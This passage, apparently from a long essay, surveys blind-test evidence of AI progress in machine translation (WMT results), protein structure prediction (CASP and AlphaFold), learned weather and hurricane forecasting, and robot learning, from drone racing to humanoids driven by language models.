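The annual Conference on Machine Translation, WMT, has since adopted much of this advice. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 language pairs. Every source text was an original, and the judges worked with whole documents or long extracts. The organisers deliberately selected difficult texts, using a program to predict which news articles, social media threads and video clips would be hardest to translate. For most pairs, judges marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100.

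Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, came first or joint first among the machines in 14 of the 16 language pairs. A professional agency also produced translations for 15 of the pairs. At least one machine was significantly better than the agency in nine of these, the best machines tied with the agency in Korean, and the agency came first in the other five.

| From English into | Agency translation | Best system |
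|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

Scores for different languages are not comparable because the judges were different people, which may matter a great deal. Six of the 15 pairs had professional translators or linguists as judges, and the agency's work was in the top group in five of those. The other nine had university staff and students or a paid online crowd as judges, and the agency was in the top group in only one. The languages also differ in how much training text they have, with less for Icelandic and Estonian than for Russian, so the judges cannot be the whole explanation. But the pattern is what we would expect from Toral and colleagues' result.

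The agency translations were also not the best people can do. Kocmi and colleagues warn that the translations did not go through the editing that a published book or a sworn translation would receive. On SlatorPod's *AI Translation State of the Art with Tom Kocmi and Alon Lavie*, Kocmi added that the translators faced fatigue and time pressure and were not allowed to start from machine output. The Russian translation in particular may have been weak, since two AI judges gave it the lowest average score of the 13 agency translations they assessed.

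Speech was the hardest material to translate, and fiction was apparently the easiest. The best translation into Estonian scored 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on video clips. The video score was probably lower because most systems worked from automatic transcripts and carried over the transcripts' mistakes. The fiction result is less impressive than it looks, because the English text was two chapters of one amateur story, which the organisers had not selected for difficulty, and because judges who look for errors may give full marks to correct but lifeless prose.

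Automatic scores were a poor substitute for any of these judges. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which its developers had trained to do well on similar measures, came first in all but one of the automatic rankings. But people gave its Egyptian Arabic translations 3.2 out of 100. Many systems given that task wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian.

### Slower judges, and the 2026 round

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, gave English–Russian translations from the 2024 round to 13 professional translators without a time limit. The original judges had spent a median of 34 seconds on each passage and marked 0.65 errors per passage. The professionals spent 6.3 minutes and marked 4.66. A separate group, which followed almost the same procedure as the original judges but had to meet stricter language requirements, spent 2.5 minutes and marked 3.34. The choice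 of judges and the time they spent therefore mattered more than the procedure.

Once more errors were recorded, differences between the translations became visible. The human translation and the best machine translation, from the company Dubformer, both averaged 83.9 points across accuracy and fluency. Dubformer and Claude 3.5 had lower weighted error totals than the human translator. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may be ahead of people in accuracy but are still behind in fluency. Most of the team work for Yandex, whose own system finished in the lower half of the comparison.

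Evidence on fluency from a small check in the 2025 round is less clear. One researcher with translation experience reread 40 Serbian documents and marked passages that departed from the English wording but sounded completely natural. These passages made up about 4 per cent of the human translation, 3.5 per cent of Gemini's and 5.7 per cent of a mid-ranked system's. Gemini made fewer errors than the human translator.

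Many of WMT's 2025 judges still worked quickly. Those for Ukrainian took 23 seconds per passage, and passages averaged roughly 100 words. Quick readers did prefer the machines' translations there, but a careful editor's judgments might reverse or widen that lead.

Even so, the trend favours machine translation. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) placed human translations in the top group for seven of 11 language pairs. A year later, on harder texts, human translations were in the top group for six of 15.

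The organisers changed the method again for 2026. WMT (2026) planned to have people compare translations directly and to include every system, rather than first removing the weaker ones based on automatic scores. The task covered 23 translation directions, according to *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026). The human standard has also changed, as WMT said that any reference translations for the related task of predicting quality scores would be machine output that people had edited or a program had selected.

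An AI judge's ranking of the 2026 entries suggests why. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), machine translations that people had edited came first or second wherever they were entered, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, behind many machines. If human judges agree, the best translations in 2026 come from people correcting machine output. The ranking is weaker evidence than human judges' votes, because an AI judge may favour text that stays close to the source, as edited machine output usually does.

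### How far the tests have widened

Critics objected that the 2018 test used isolated sentences, inexpert judges and text that was not originally Chinese. Systems now match or beat agency translations of whole, original documents in many widely spoken languages, though professional judges still often prefer the human version. Speech recognition now has low error rates beyond telephone calls between strangers. The rate is about 10 per cent for business meetings and noisy recordings in English, and character error rates are below 10 per cent in many other languages. These results favour the view that the present boom is a break from earlier ones, particularly because the winning translation system in most languages was a general-purpose model given only a written instruction.

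People who look for failures still find them in short, ordinary sentences. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects texts, images and recordings that leading models translate badly, 3,456 in all, across 109 languages. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The nurses must be men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses. A human translator got it right. Each example gives the AI judge a rule, in this case to check the nurses' gender, because a model that missed the clue when translating would probably miss it again when judging.

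Contributors chose these examples because models fail on them, so the examples do not show how often a typical user will meet such an error. But they support part of the narrow-task view, because they show that a model can translate most sentences into fluent Czech and still fail to connect two facts that any reader would connect.

Models also struggle with specialist vocabulary. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), which covers a contest on English–Turkish scientific texts, found models well behind human experts at using the terms specialists had prescribed. A small model trained for the task did better than GPT-5.2 at correcting whole translations with a glossary.

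Languages with little written text are furthest behind. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026), about a translator for one Amazonian language, cites a system that covers 1,600 languages, but a system can cover a language and still handle it poorly. In WMT's 2025 test of Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 9.8 points out of 100, and several systems often answered in Swahili. The human translation scored 9.6, and the four judges hardly agreed, so there is not yet a reliable way to tell good Maasai translations from bad ones.

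## Predicting protein structures and the weather

Most tests of AI use photographs or sentences for which somebody has already written down the answers. Nobody yet has the answer for tomorrow's temperature, or for the shape of a protein that no laboratory has measured. A computer can check an AI-written mathematical proof line by line, but checking these predictions takes a thermometer or an experiment. Good results are therefore hard to attribute to memorization or a convenient choice of test, which makes them the strongest evidence for the view that the present boom is a break from earlier ones.

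### Data leakage

Data leakage happens when information about the test gets into the training. Suppose a hospital has ten X-rays from each of 1,000 patients, and researchers split the 10,000 pictures at random into a training set and a test set. Nearly every patient then has pictures in both. A network can learn to recognise a patient's ribs and repeat that patient's diagnosis. It would then score well on the test but fail on new patients.

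*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, lists reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. The two also re-examined studies of civil war in which complex machine learning had seemed to predict outbreaks much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one study, researchers had filled gaps in the data using the training and test sets together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected such errors, the complex methods did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

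Splitting old data more carefully helps, but researchers who have the answers can still run the test many times and publish the best result. In a blind test, nobody has the answers until the predictions have been submitted.

### The CASP test and its score

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which chemists call residues once they are part of the chain. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding the order of the residues is easy, but measuring the shape with X-rays or an electron microscope can take months or years. Structure prediction is the attempt to compute the shape from the order.

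John Moult of the University of Maryland and others founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994 to test such methods, according to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*. It takes place every two years. Laboratories that have just measured a protein's structure, or are about to, keep the structure secret and give the organisers the order of residues. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers choose proteins that are harder than average to predict, and research groups typically have three weeks to send in predictions. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the category they judge, then compare the predictions with the measured structures.

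The main score is the global distance test (GDT). A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one as closely as it can and works out how far each residue's central carbon atom is from its true position. It then finds the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and averages the four figures. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. If 60 per cent of residues lie within 1 ångström, 80 per cent within 2, 90 per cent within 4 and 98 per cent within 8, the score is

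GDT = (60 + 80 + 90 + 98) / 4 = 82

A score of about 20 means the prediction is largely random, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. Moult informally considers a score of about 90 comparable to an experimental result.

### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

The hardest proteins in CASP are those with no detectable relative among known structures. Progress on them was slow for two decades. DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold in 2018 and a redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, in 2020.

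| Year | Best group | Median GDT on the hardest proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | A university group | about 40 |
| 2018 | AlphaFold | just under 60 |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | 87 |

AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins in the 2020 round of CASP. CASP also ranks groups by how far they score above the average entrant. On that measure, AlphaFold 2 scored two to three times as high as the groups behind it, although they had also improved a great deal, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* notes.

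Moult told *Nature* that "in some sense the problem is solved". Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, was suspicious enough to set an extra test, on which he told *Science* that AlphaFold 2's developers "could not possibly have cheated". His laboratory had tried for ten years to work out the structure of a protein from an ancient group of microbes, and had failed despite having X-ray data on it. AlphaFold 2's prediction let his team make sense of the data in half an hour.

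### How AlphaFold 2 works

The program starts by searching databases for related proteins in other species and lining up their sequences, which contain clues to the protein's shape. Suppose residues 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein. A mutation that makes residue 12 larger may do harm unless residue 80 becomes smaller, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. A network that detects this pattern can predict that the two residues are close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

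AlphaFold 2 also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of residues, which makes 90,000 entries for a protein of 300. Each entry holds information the network has computed about how that pair is arranged. The network uses the aligned sequences to improve the table and the table to interpret the sequences, mostly by self-attention, over 48 blocks of layers. It also compares entries in threes. If residue 12 is 5 ångströms from residue 80, and residue 80 is 5 ångströms from residue 150, then residues 12 and 150 cannot be more than 10 ångströms apart.

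A second part, the structure module, turns this table into a shape. It treats each residue as a small rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at one point, and then moves and rotates them in eight rounds. The program then feeds the result back to the beginning and repeats the process several times.

AlphaFold also estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well the predicted structure around each residue will match the one found by experiment. DeepMind could train this estimate because it knew the true structures of the training proteins. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* reports that AlphaFold's confidence score was better at picking the best of other groups' 2020 predictions than any method entered for that purpose. Biologists can therefore tell which parts of a prediction to trust, which chatbot users usually cannot do with an answer.

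AlphaFold 2 uses deep learning, but it fits awkwardly with Sutton's argument for general methods. Its search for related sequences and its comparison of entries in threes both came from people who knew about evolution and geometry.

### What structure prediction still gets wrong

CASP (2026), the organisers' account of the latest round, describes a second jump in 2022, when groups building on AlphaFold 2 became much better at predicting how several proteins fit together in a complex. But the results of the 2024 round, CASP16, "suggest a performance plateau".

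For single proteins, the plateau is mostly a sign of success. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* describes predicting the fold of one compact section of a protein as nearly solved, because for every section tested in 2024, at least one group predicted the fold correctly. AlphaFold's main clue often cannot help with the problems that remain hard. Some viral proteins have few known relatives to compare. An antibody develops within one person's body in weeks, so there is no long record of its residues changing together with those of its target. CASP calls antibody-target complexes "a major failure area" for deep learning.

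Predictions are worse for RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds into working shapes. In CASP16, deep learning usually did no better than older methods on RNA and DNA, and both failed badly when no similar structure was known. Even *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16*, from the group whose submissions included the best models of RNA assemblies, stresses the low accuracy of the whole field. Proteins that move are also difficult, because many of them work by switching between shapes and AlphaFold 2 normally gives only one.

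The most important gap for medicine concerns small molecules, which make up most drugs. AlphaFold 3 (2024) and similar programs predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together. In 2025, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested several of them on about 2,600 structures that laboratories had released after the programs' training data ended. Accuracy fell steeply as the structures became less like those in the training data. A test set that resembled the training set would have hidden this effect of distribution shift. In August 2026, the OpenBind project released 717 new structures of proteins with small molecules attached, which developers can use for such tests (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*).

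Some predictions are physically implausible. DeepMind reported that 4.4 per cent of AlphaFold 3's predictions on one benchmark had parts in the wrong mirror-image form, and that the program sometimes put atoms on top of one another. Matthew Masters and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by using a computer to replace the residues around a protein's binding pocket with bulky ones that would fill the space. The programs they tested still tended to put the molecule in the blocked pocket, so they seem to have memorised where it usually goes without learning why.

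In CASP17, the 2026 round, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a Xinhua news agency report by Mao and Yang (2026). The rankings do not show whether accuracy has risen above the plateau. The winning method runs several existing prediction programs side by side and selects the best result, which is some evidence that progress now comes partly from combining programs.

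### From structures to medicines

Biologists adopted these tools quickly. DeepMind published predictions for about 200 million proteins in 2022 and later reported more than 3 million users. In May 2026 the makers of another program, ESMFold2, released an open atlas. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes the atlas as a vast increase in the known protein universe. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins.

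Medicines take longer to develop. In 2023 the company Insilico Medicine and academic partners looked for a molecule that would attach to CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer. Nobody had measured the protein's shape, so they used a structure predicted by AlphaFold. They made seven candidates and, within 30 days of choosing the target, found one that attached weakly. Chemists could start from that molecule, but it would need much more work to become a drug.

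Insilico's rentosertib has gone further. The company used AI to choose the target and design the molecule, then tested it in a trial of 71 people with a disease that scars the lungs. After 12 weeks, average lung capacity had risen by 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fallen by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 people, so the result needs to be confirmed in a larger trial. It also supports the use of AI in drug design generally more than it supports structure prediction.

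A better protein structure speeds up only an early part of drug development. Most drugs that reach human trials fail there because they do too little good or too much harm, and researchers can predict little about either from the shape of one protein. Diagnosis programs in the 1980s had a similar limitation, since the task they did well took up only a small part of a doctor's day. But biologists use predicted structures for much besides drugs, so demand for them does not depend on their leading to a new medicine.

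### How a learned weather forecast works

Conventional weather forecasts come from physics simulations run on supercomputers. A simulation divides the atmosphere into boxes and starts with an estimate of the temperature, pressure, wind and moisture in each. It then uses equations for the motion of air and the flow of heat to calculate the conditions in every box a few minutes later, and repeats this step until the forecast reaches next week. The model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is widely regarded as the best.

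To make a learned forecast, developers train a neural network to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state. The network uses no equations of motion. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models detect relationships in past weather that are too subtle for a person to find.

DeepMind trained its forecasting model GraphCast (2023) on 39 years of weather data. The model uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to make the next one. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and less than a minute on one specialised chip. GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's leading single forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

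A single forecast cannot show how uncertain it is. Small errors in the starting state grow, so forecasters run a physical model perhaps 50 times from slightly different starts. If 20 of the 50 runs in this ensemble predict rain, the chance of rain is about 40 per cent. DeepMind's GenCast (2024) does the same with a learned model. It starts each step with random noise and refines that into a plausible state of the atmosphere, so different noise gives a different forecast. GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures.

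These were tests on past years. ECMWF put its own learned model into daily use in February 2025, alongside the physical one, and added a learned ensemble that July. The US weather service introduced a learned model in December 2025.

### Two hurricane seasons

A hurricane forecast is a blind test because forecasters have to publish it before the storm arrives. In 2025, Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted storm positions five days ahead with an average error of 165 nautical miles, compared with about 360 for the main American physical model, according to heise online's *AI beats meteorologists*. The National Hurricane Center's review of its 2025 forecasts found that its human forecasters beat most models, but that DeepMind's was slightly better than they were at short range.

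DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives Franklin's figures up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's track errors at five days were as much as 30 per cent smaller than the official forecast's. The official forecasters could consult DeepMind's output, since the center had begun using AI models as guidance during the 2025 season, according to the National Weather Service.

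Hurricane Isaias hit Destin, Florida, in October. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest on the location. The European and American physical ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours late, according to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026). Isaias was the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year, while the eastern Pacific had ten, according to Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026). Most of the season's evidence therefore comes from the Pacific.

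Predicting a storm's strength has proved harder. In 2026, DeepMind's model only matched the official forecast of strength, and a method that blends several models and corrects their usual errors did better than both. ECMWF's learned model tracked storms well in 2025 but underestimated their strength so badly that Lowry rates it worse than a simple average of past storms. A correction that ECMWF introduced in August 2026 cut the error to a third of its size when applied to the 2025 storms.

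For someone deciding whether to evacuate a town, a forecast's consistency matters as well as its average error. DeepMind's early forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, were more accurate than the official ones but shifted much more from one run to the next. The center's forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy to avoid such shifts.

### Record-breaking weather

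Learned models learn only from past weather, so they should be worst at predicting weather without precedent. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this systematically in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each square of land on a global grid and each month of the year, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They then looked for later readings that broke these records. For 2020 they found 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind, though the same event often broke records in neighbouring squares.

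Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi, a Chinese learned model, generally beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast. But for record-breaking weather, HRES was better than every learned model at almost all forecast ranges, and its lead was largest a few days ahead. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record. HRES also did better than a version of GraphCast whose training data included the test year, which should have given that version an advantage. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, concluded in a statement from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

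Two replies published in October 2026 argue that the comparison was unfair because the models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C. A forecast of 39°C has a squared error of 9 either way, while a forecast of 42°C has a squared error of 0 or 36, an average of 18. Training therefore teaches a model to forecast 39°C, which is below the record, even though there is a 50% chance of breaking it. If researchers then check only the days that reached 42°C, they will find the forecast 3°C too low.

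This explains why the learned models predicted too few records, but not why HRES had smaller errors, since a physical forecast that picked 36°C or 42°C at random would do worse on the hot days. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely reason for temperature. Zhang and colleagues had followed the usual practice of measuring each type of model against a different reconstruction of the actual weather. When Van Velthoven and colleagues measured all the models against one of these, ERA5, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES on record heat and cold. When they used the other for all the models, HRES had smaller errors. For the strength of record winds, HRES had smaller errors with either reconstruction.

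*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ensembles, which avoid the problem with averages. It uses forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from ECMWF's physical ensemble and from two learned ones, WeatherNext 2 and an operational form of GenCast. Its main measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If a model gives a 40 per cent chance that a record will be broken, and it is, the score is 0.6 squared, or 0.36.

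| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for record heat, three days ahead (%) | Records hotter than every member (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | – | 39–45 |
| Physical, with a statistical correction | 14 | 9–16 |
| GenCast | 21 | 11–21 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24 | 9–17 |

The second row is the fairer comparison because weather services usually correct their physical forecasts, and the correction removes much of the physical ensemble's disadvantage. The learned ensembles also did better against readings from 5,778 weather stations, although about half of the records at those stations were hotter than anything the learned ensembles had forecast.

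Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on the same year, with similar results for heat and cold and mixed ones for wind. For record heat two days ahead, they found that about 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's gain came from giving less probability to records that did not happen. When records did occur, its forecasts were slightly worse overall than the physical ensemble's. Fewer false alarms are useful, but people who want a warning of unprecedented heat will care more about how accurate the forecasts are when that heat occurs.

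Zhang and colleagues had expected learned ensembles to have the same weakness in predicting record-breaking weather. Evidence from 2022 suggests that they don't for heat and cold, but it is inconclusive for wind. Local records, however, are a weaker test than weather that is unprecedented anywhere. A summer temperature that London has never had is ordinary in Baghdad, so the training data of a global model contain many examples of it.

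A harder test is to remove one kind of weather from the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun and colleagues retrained a learned model, FourCastNet, without any storms of Category 3 to 5, and it then failed to forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed such storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. FourCastNet is older than the ensembles tested on data from 2022, so newer models might do better, but the result supports the concern that learned models may fail on weather that has no precedent anywhere.

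### The archives behind both successes

Learned weather models depend on physical models for data, so they have not replaced them. Most learned models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. It combines observations with a physical model, which fills in the places and heights where nobody took a measurement. Most learned models also start each forecast from a physical model's estimate of the current weather. Wessel and colleagues found that learned models pick up the errors of whichever reconstruction they trained on. Developers have begun to build models that work directly from observations, but for now weather services still need a physical model to run a learned one.

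AlphaFold 2 also relied on existing data, training on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured and deposited in a public archive over half a century. Predicting protein structures and forecasting the weather are also both close to fully specified tasks, so these successes are consistent with the narrow-task view. Blind tests show that the predictions are accurate, but they do not show that AI can do as well in fields without such archives.

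Tests of general-purpose models give early evidence of how much the archives matter. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, December 2026) measured how well coding agents, language models that write and run their own programs, predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of known sequences and structures. Without the databases, their accuracy dropped sharply, and they were barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts.

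## Robots, drones and driverless cars

Unlike a weather forecast, a robot's actions change the conditions it has to deal with next. Robotics also has no equivalent of the archives used to train AlphaFold and GraphCast, because nobody spent decades recording how hands pick things up. Many sceptics therefore expected movement to be one of the last things AI would master.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known account of the problem. In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls that reasoning programs already did their jobs about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Twenty years later, his university had computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but still nobody had a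 robot that could reliably move the pieces.

Moravec concluded that "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting", and he attributed this to evolution. Animals have had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do this extremely well, and people don't notice the skill because everybody has it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. He estimated that an average computer was a million times more capable than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving.

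If the deficit was mainly in computing power, faster machines would remove it. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have enough power in the 2020s. In 1991 Moravec had forecast household robots that could clean bathrooms and cook by 2010, which did not happen. He had also forecast that robots in the 2020s would practise a task in simulation before doing it, which is close to how many robots now learn. He had less faith in neural networks, which he listed among the fads of the 1980s.

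People who hold the narrow-task view have another reason for doubt. Housework is far from being a specified task, and faster computers would not change that.

### How a robot learns to move

A learned controller, or policy, is a network that takes in the current sensor readings and produces the next action, such as a set of motor commands, many times a second. One way to train a policy is reinforcement learning, with a score, or reward, that the robot's designers define. For walking, the reward at each moment might be

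reward = forward speed − 0.1 × energy used − 10 if the robot falls

The training program adds small random variations to the robot's actions and reinforces those that lead to a higher total reward. The robot falls thousands of times before it walks, which would wreck a real machine, so developers usually train in a simulator. A computer that simulates 4,000 robots at normal speed provides more than five months of practice in an hour.

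No simulator matches reality exactly. A policy trained only on a simulated floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8 may slip on a real floor with a coefficient of 0.6. Developers therefore randomise the simulated physics. The floor may be slippery in one attempt, the robot a fifth heavier in the next, and its motors slow to respond in another. The policy must learn movements that work across the whole range of conditions, which probably includes those of the real floor. This prepares the robot for distribution shift, the difference between training and real conditions, but only in the properties that developers thought to vary.

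Imitation learning needs neither a reward nor a simulator. A person operates the robot by remote control through the same short task, often hundreds of times, and the developers train a network to predict the person's next action from the camera images. Its weakness is that errors compound. Suppose the policy has a probability e of slipping at each step, and a slip puts it in a situation that no demonstration covered, so that everything it does afterwards is wrong. A slip spoils all the remaining steps, so over T steps the expected number of bad ones is about

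e × T² / 2

If a robot slips on average once in 10,000 steps and never recovers from a slip, it will average about 50 bad steps in a 1,000-step task. If it recovered immediately, it would average 0.1. For this reason, developers also record people correcting the robot's mistakes.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model combines imitation with pre-training. Developers take a network already trained on images and text and train it further on robot demonstrations so that it produces actions. The robot may then be able to follow an instruction about a watering can even if no demonstration included one, because the earlier training data contained plenty of them. Many humanoids use two models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). One makes a plan and gives instructions, and the other, a VLA model, turns each instruction into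 low-level commands.

### From the falls of 2015 to the drone race of 2023

In June 2015 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest for disaster-response robots. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, such as driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs, while its operators directed it over a deliberately poor radio link. Three of the 23 teams completed all eight. Many robots fell, some while opening the door or stepping out of the vehicle. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, avoided much of the walking by kneeling and rolling on wheels. Engineers had written most of the control software by hand.

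Four years later, OpenAI showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program chose the moves, and a learned policy controlled the fingers. OpenAI trained the policy on the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, varying the simulated physics more widely each time the policy could handle the existing variation. The hand could keep going in a rubber glove or with two fingers tied together, although it had practised neither. But in ten trials of the best policy, it solved a fully scrambled cube only twice and got at least halfway six times. A full solution took 43 successful moves, counting turns of a face and flips of the whole cube, so finishing one time in five corresponds to a success rate of about 96 per cent on each move.

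Robots improved faster at walking than at handling objects. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported that a four-legged robot had completed an hour-long hike in the Alps without falling, in about the time recommended for people. They had trained the robot's control policy in simulation. The policy learned to rely on the feel of the ground when snow or tall grass made the robot's other sensors unreliable.

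Drones then reached the level of human champions. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported in *Nature* in 2023 that their drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots and flown the fastest lap by half a second. Swift used only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. The team trained its policy in simulation for less than an hour on a desktop machine, rewarding it for progress towards the next gate. They then flew the real drone, measured how its flight differed from the simulation, corrected the simulation and trained the policy a little more.

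Drone racing is an almost fully specified task, with a known track, a clock and a good simulator. Swift also needed conditions to stay as they were in training. A human pilot could often fly on after a collision, but Swift had not learned to recover from one, and a change in the lighting could have confused its vision system. The hike is better evidence for the view that this boom is different, because nobody had built a simulation of that mountain.

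### Humanoids and language models in 2026

In July 2026 DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, its first model to control a whole humanoid and not just the upper body. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the Apollo 2 robot, when told to put a watering can in a bin on the bottom shelf, walked to the table and picked up the can. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the company's own success rates, which varied widely. Apollo picked objects up from a shelf in 76 per cent of attempts and from the floor in 46 per cent. With many-jointed hands, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92 per cent of attempts. Screwing one in, which requires lining up the thread, succeeded in only 36 per cent.

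Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called it DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model. In the company's tests, success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0 to 93 per cent, and at moving a mug from its hook to a table from 29 to 75 per cent, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 0 to 52 per cent. The zero may reflect the test set-up more than the older model's ability, since Gemini Robotics 2 had managed 32 per cent on a dustpan task in July.

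The best-known result comes from working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, with a success rate of 96 per cent. This was a proof of concept, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google did not disclose how many attempts it covered, how long it lasted or how fast the line ran. The job is also fairly well specified, since the parts, their locations and the correct contents of each container are known.

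In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, after which it kept only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts at each task in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

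Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

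Moravec's paradox, the observation that arithmetic is easier for machines than physical tasks such as laundry, doesn't fully explain these results, because the models were good at moving the beads of an abacus, which also takes precise movement. The harder tasks involve cloth, which has no fixed shape, or a tight space that the robot's own hand hides from its camera.

Tests on real robots show how quickly these limits are changing. The robotics company XDOF had language models operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The average success rate rose from 19.6 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot in a rope. It also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

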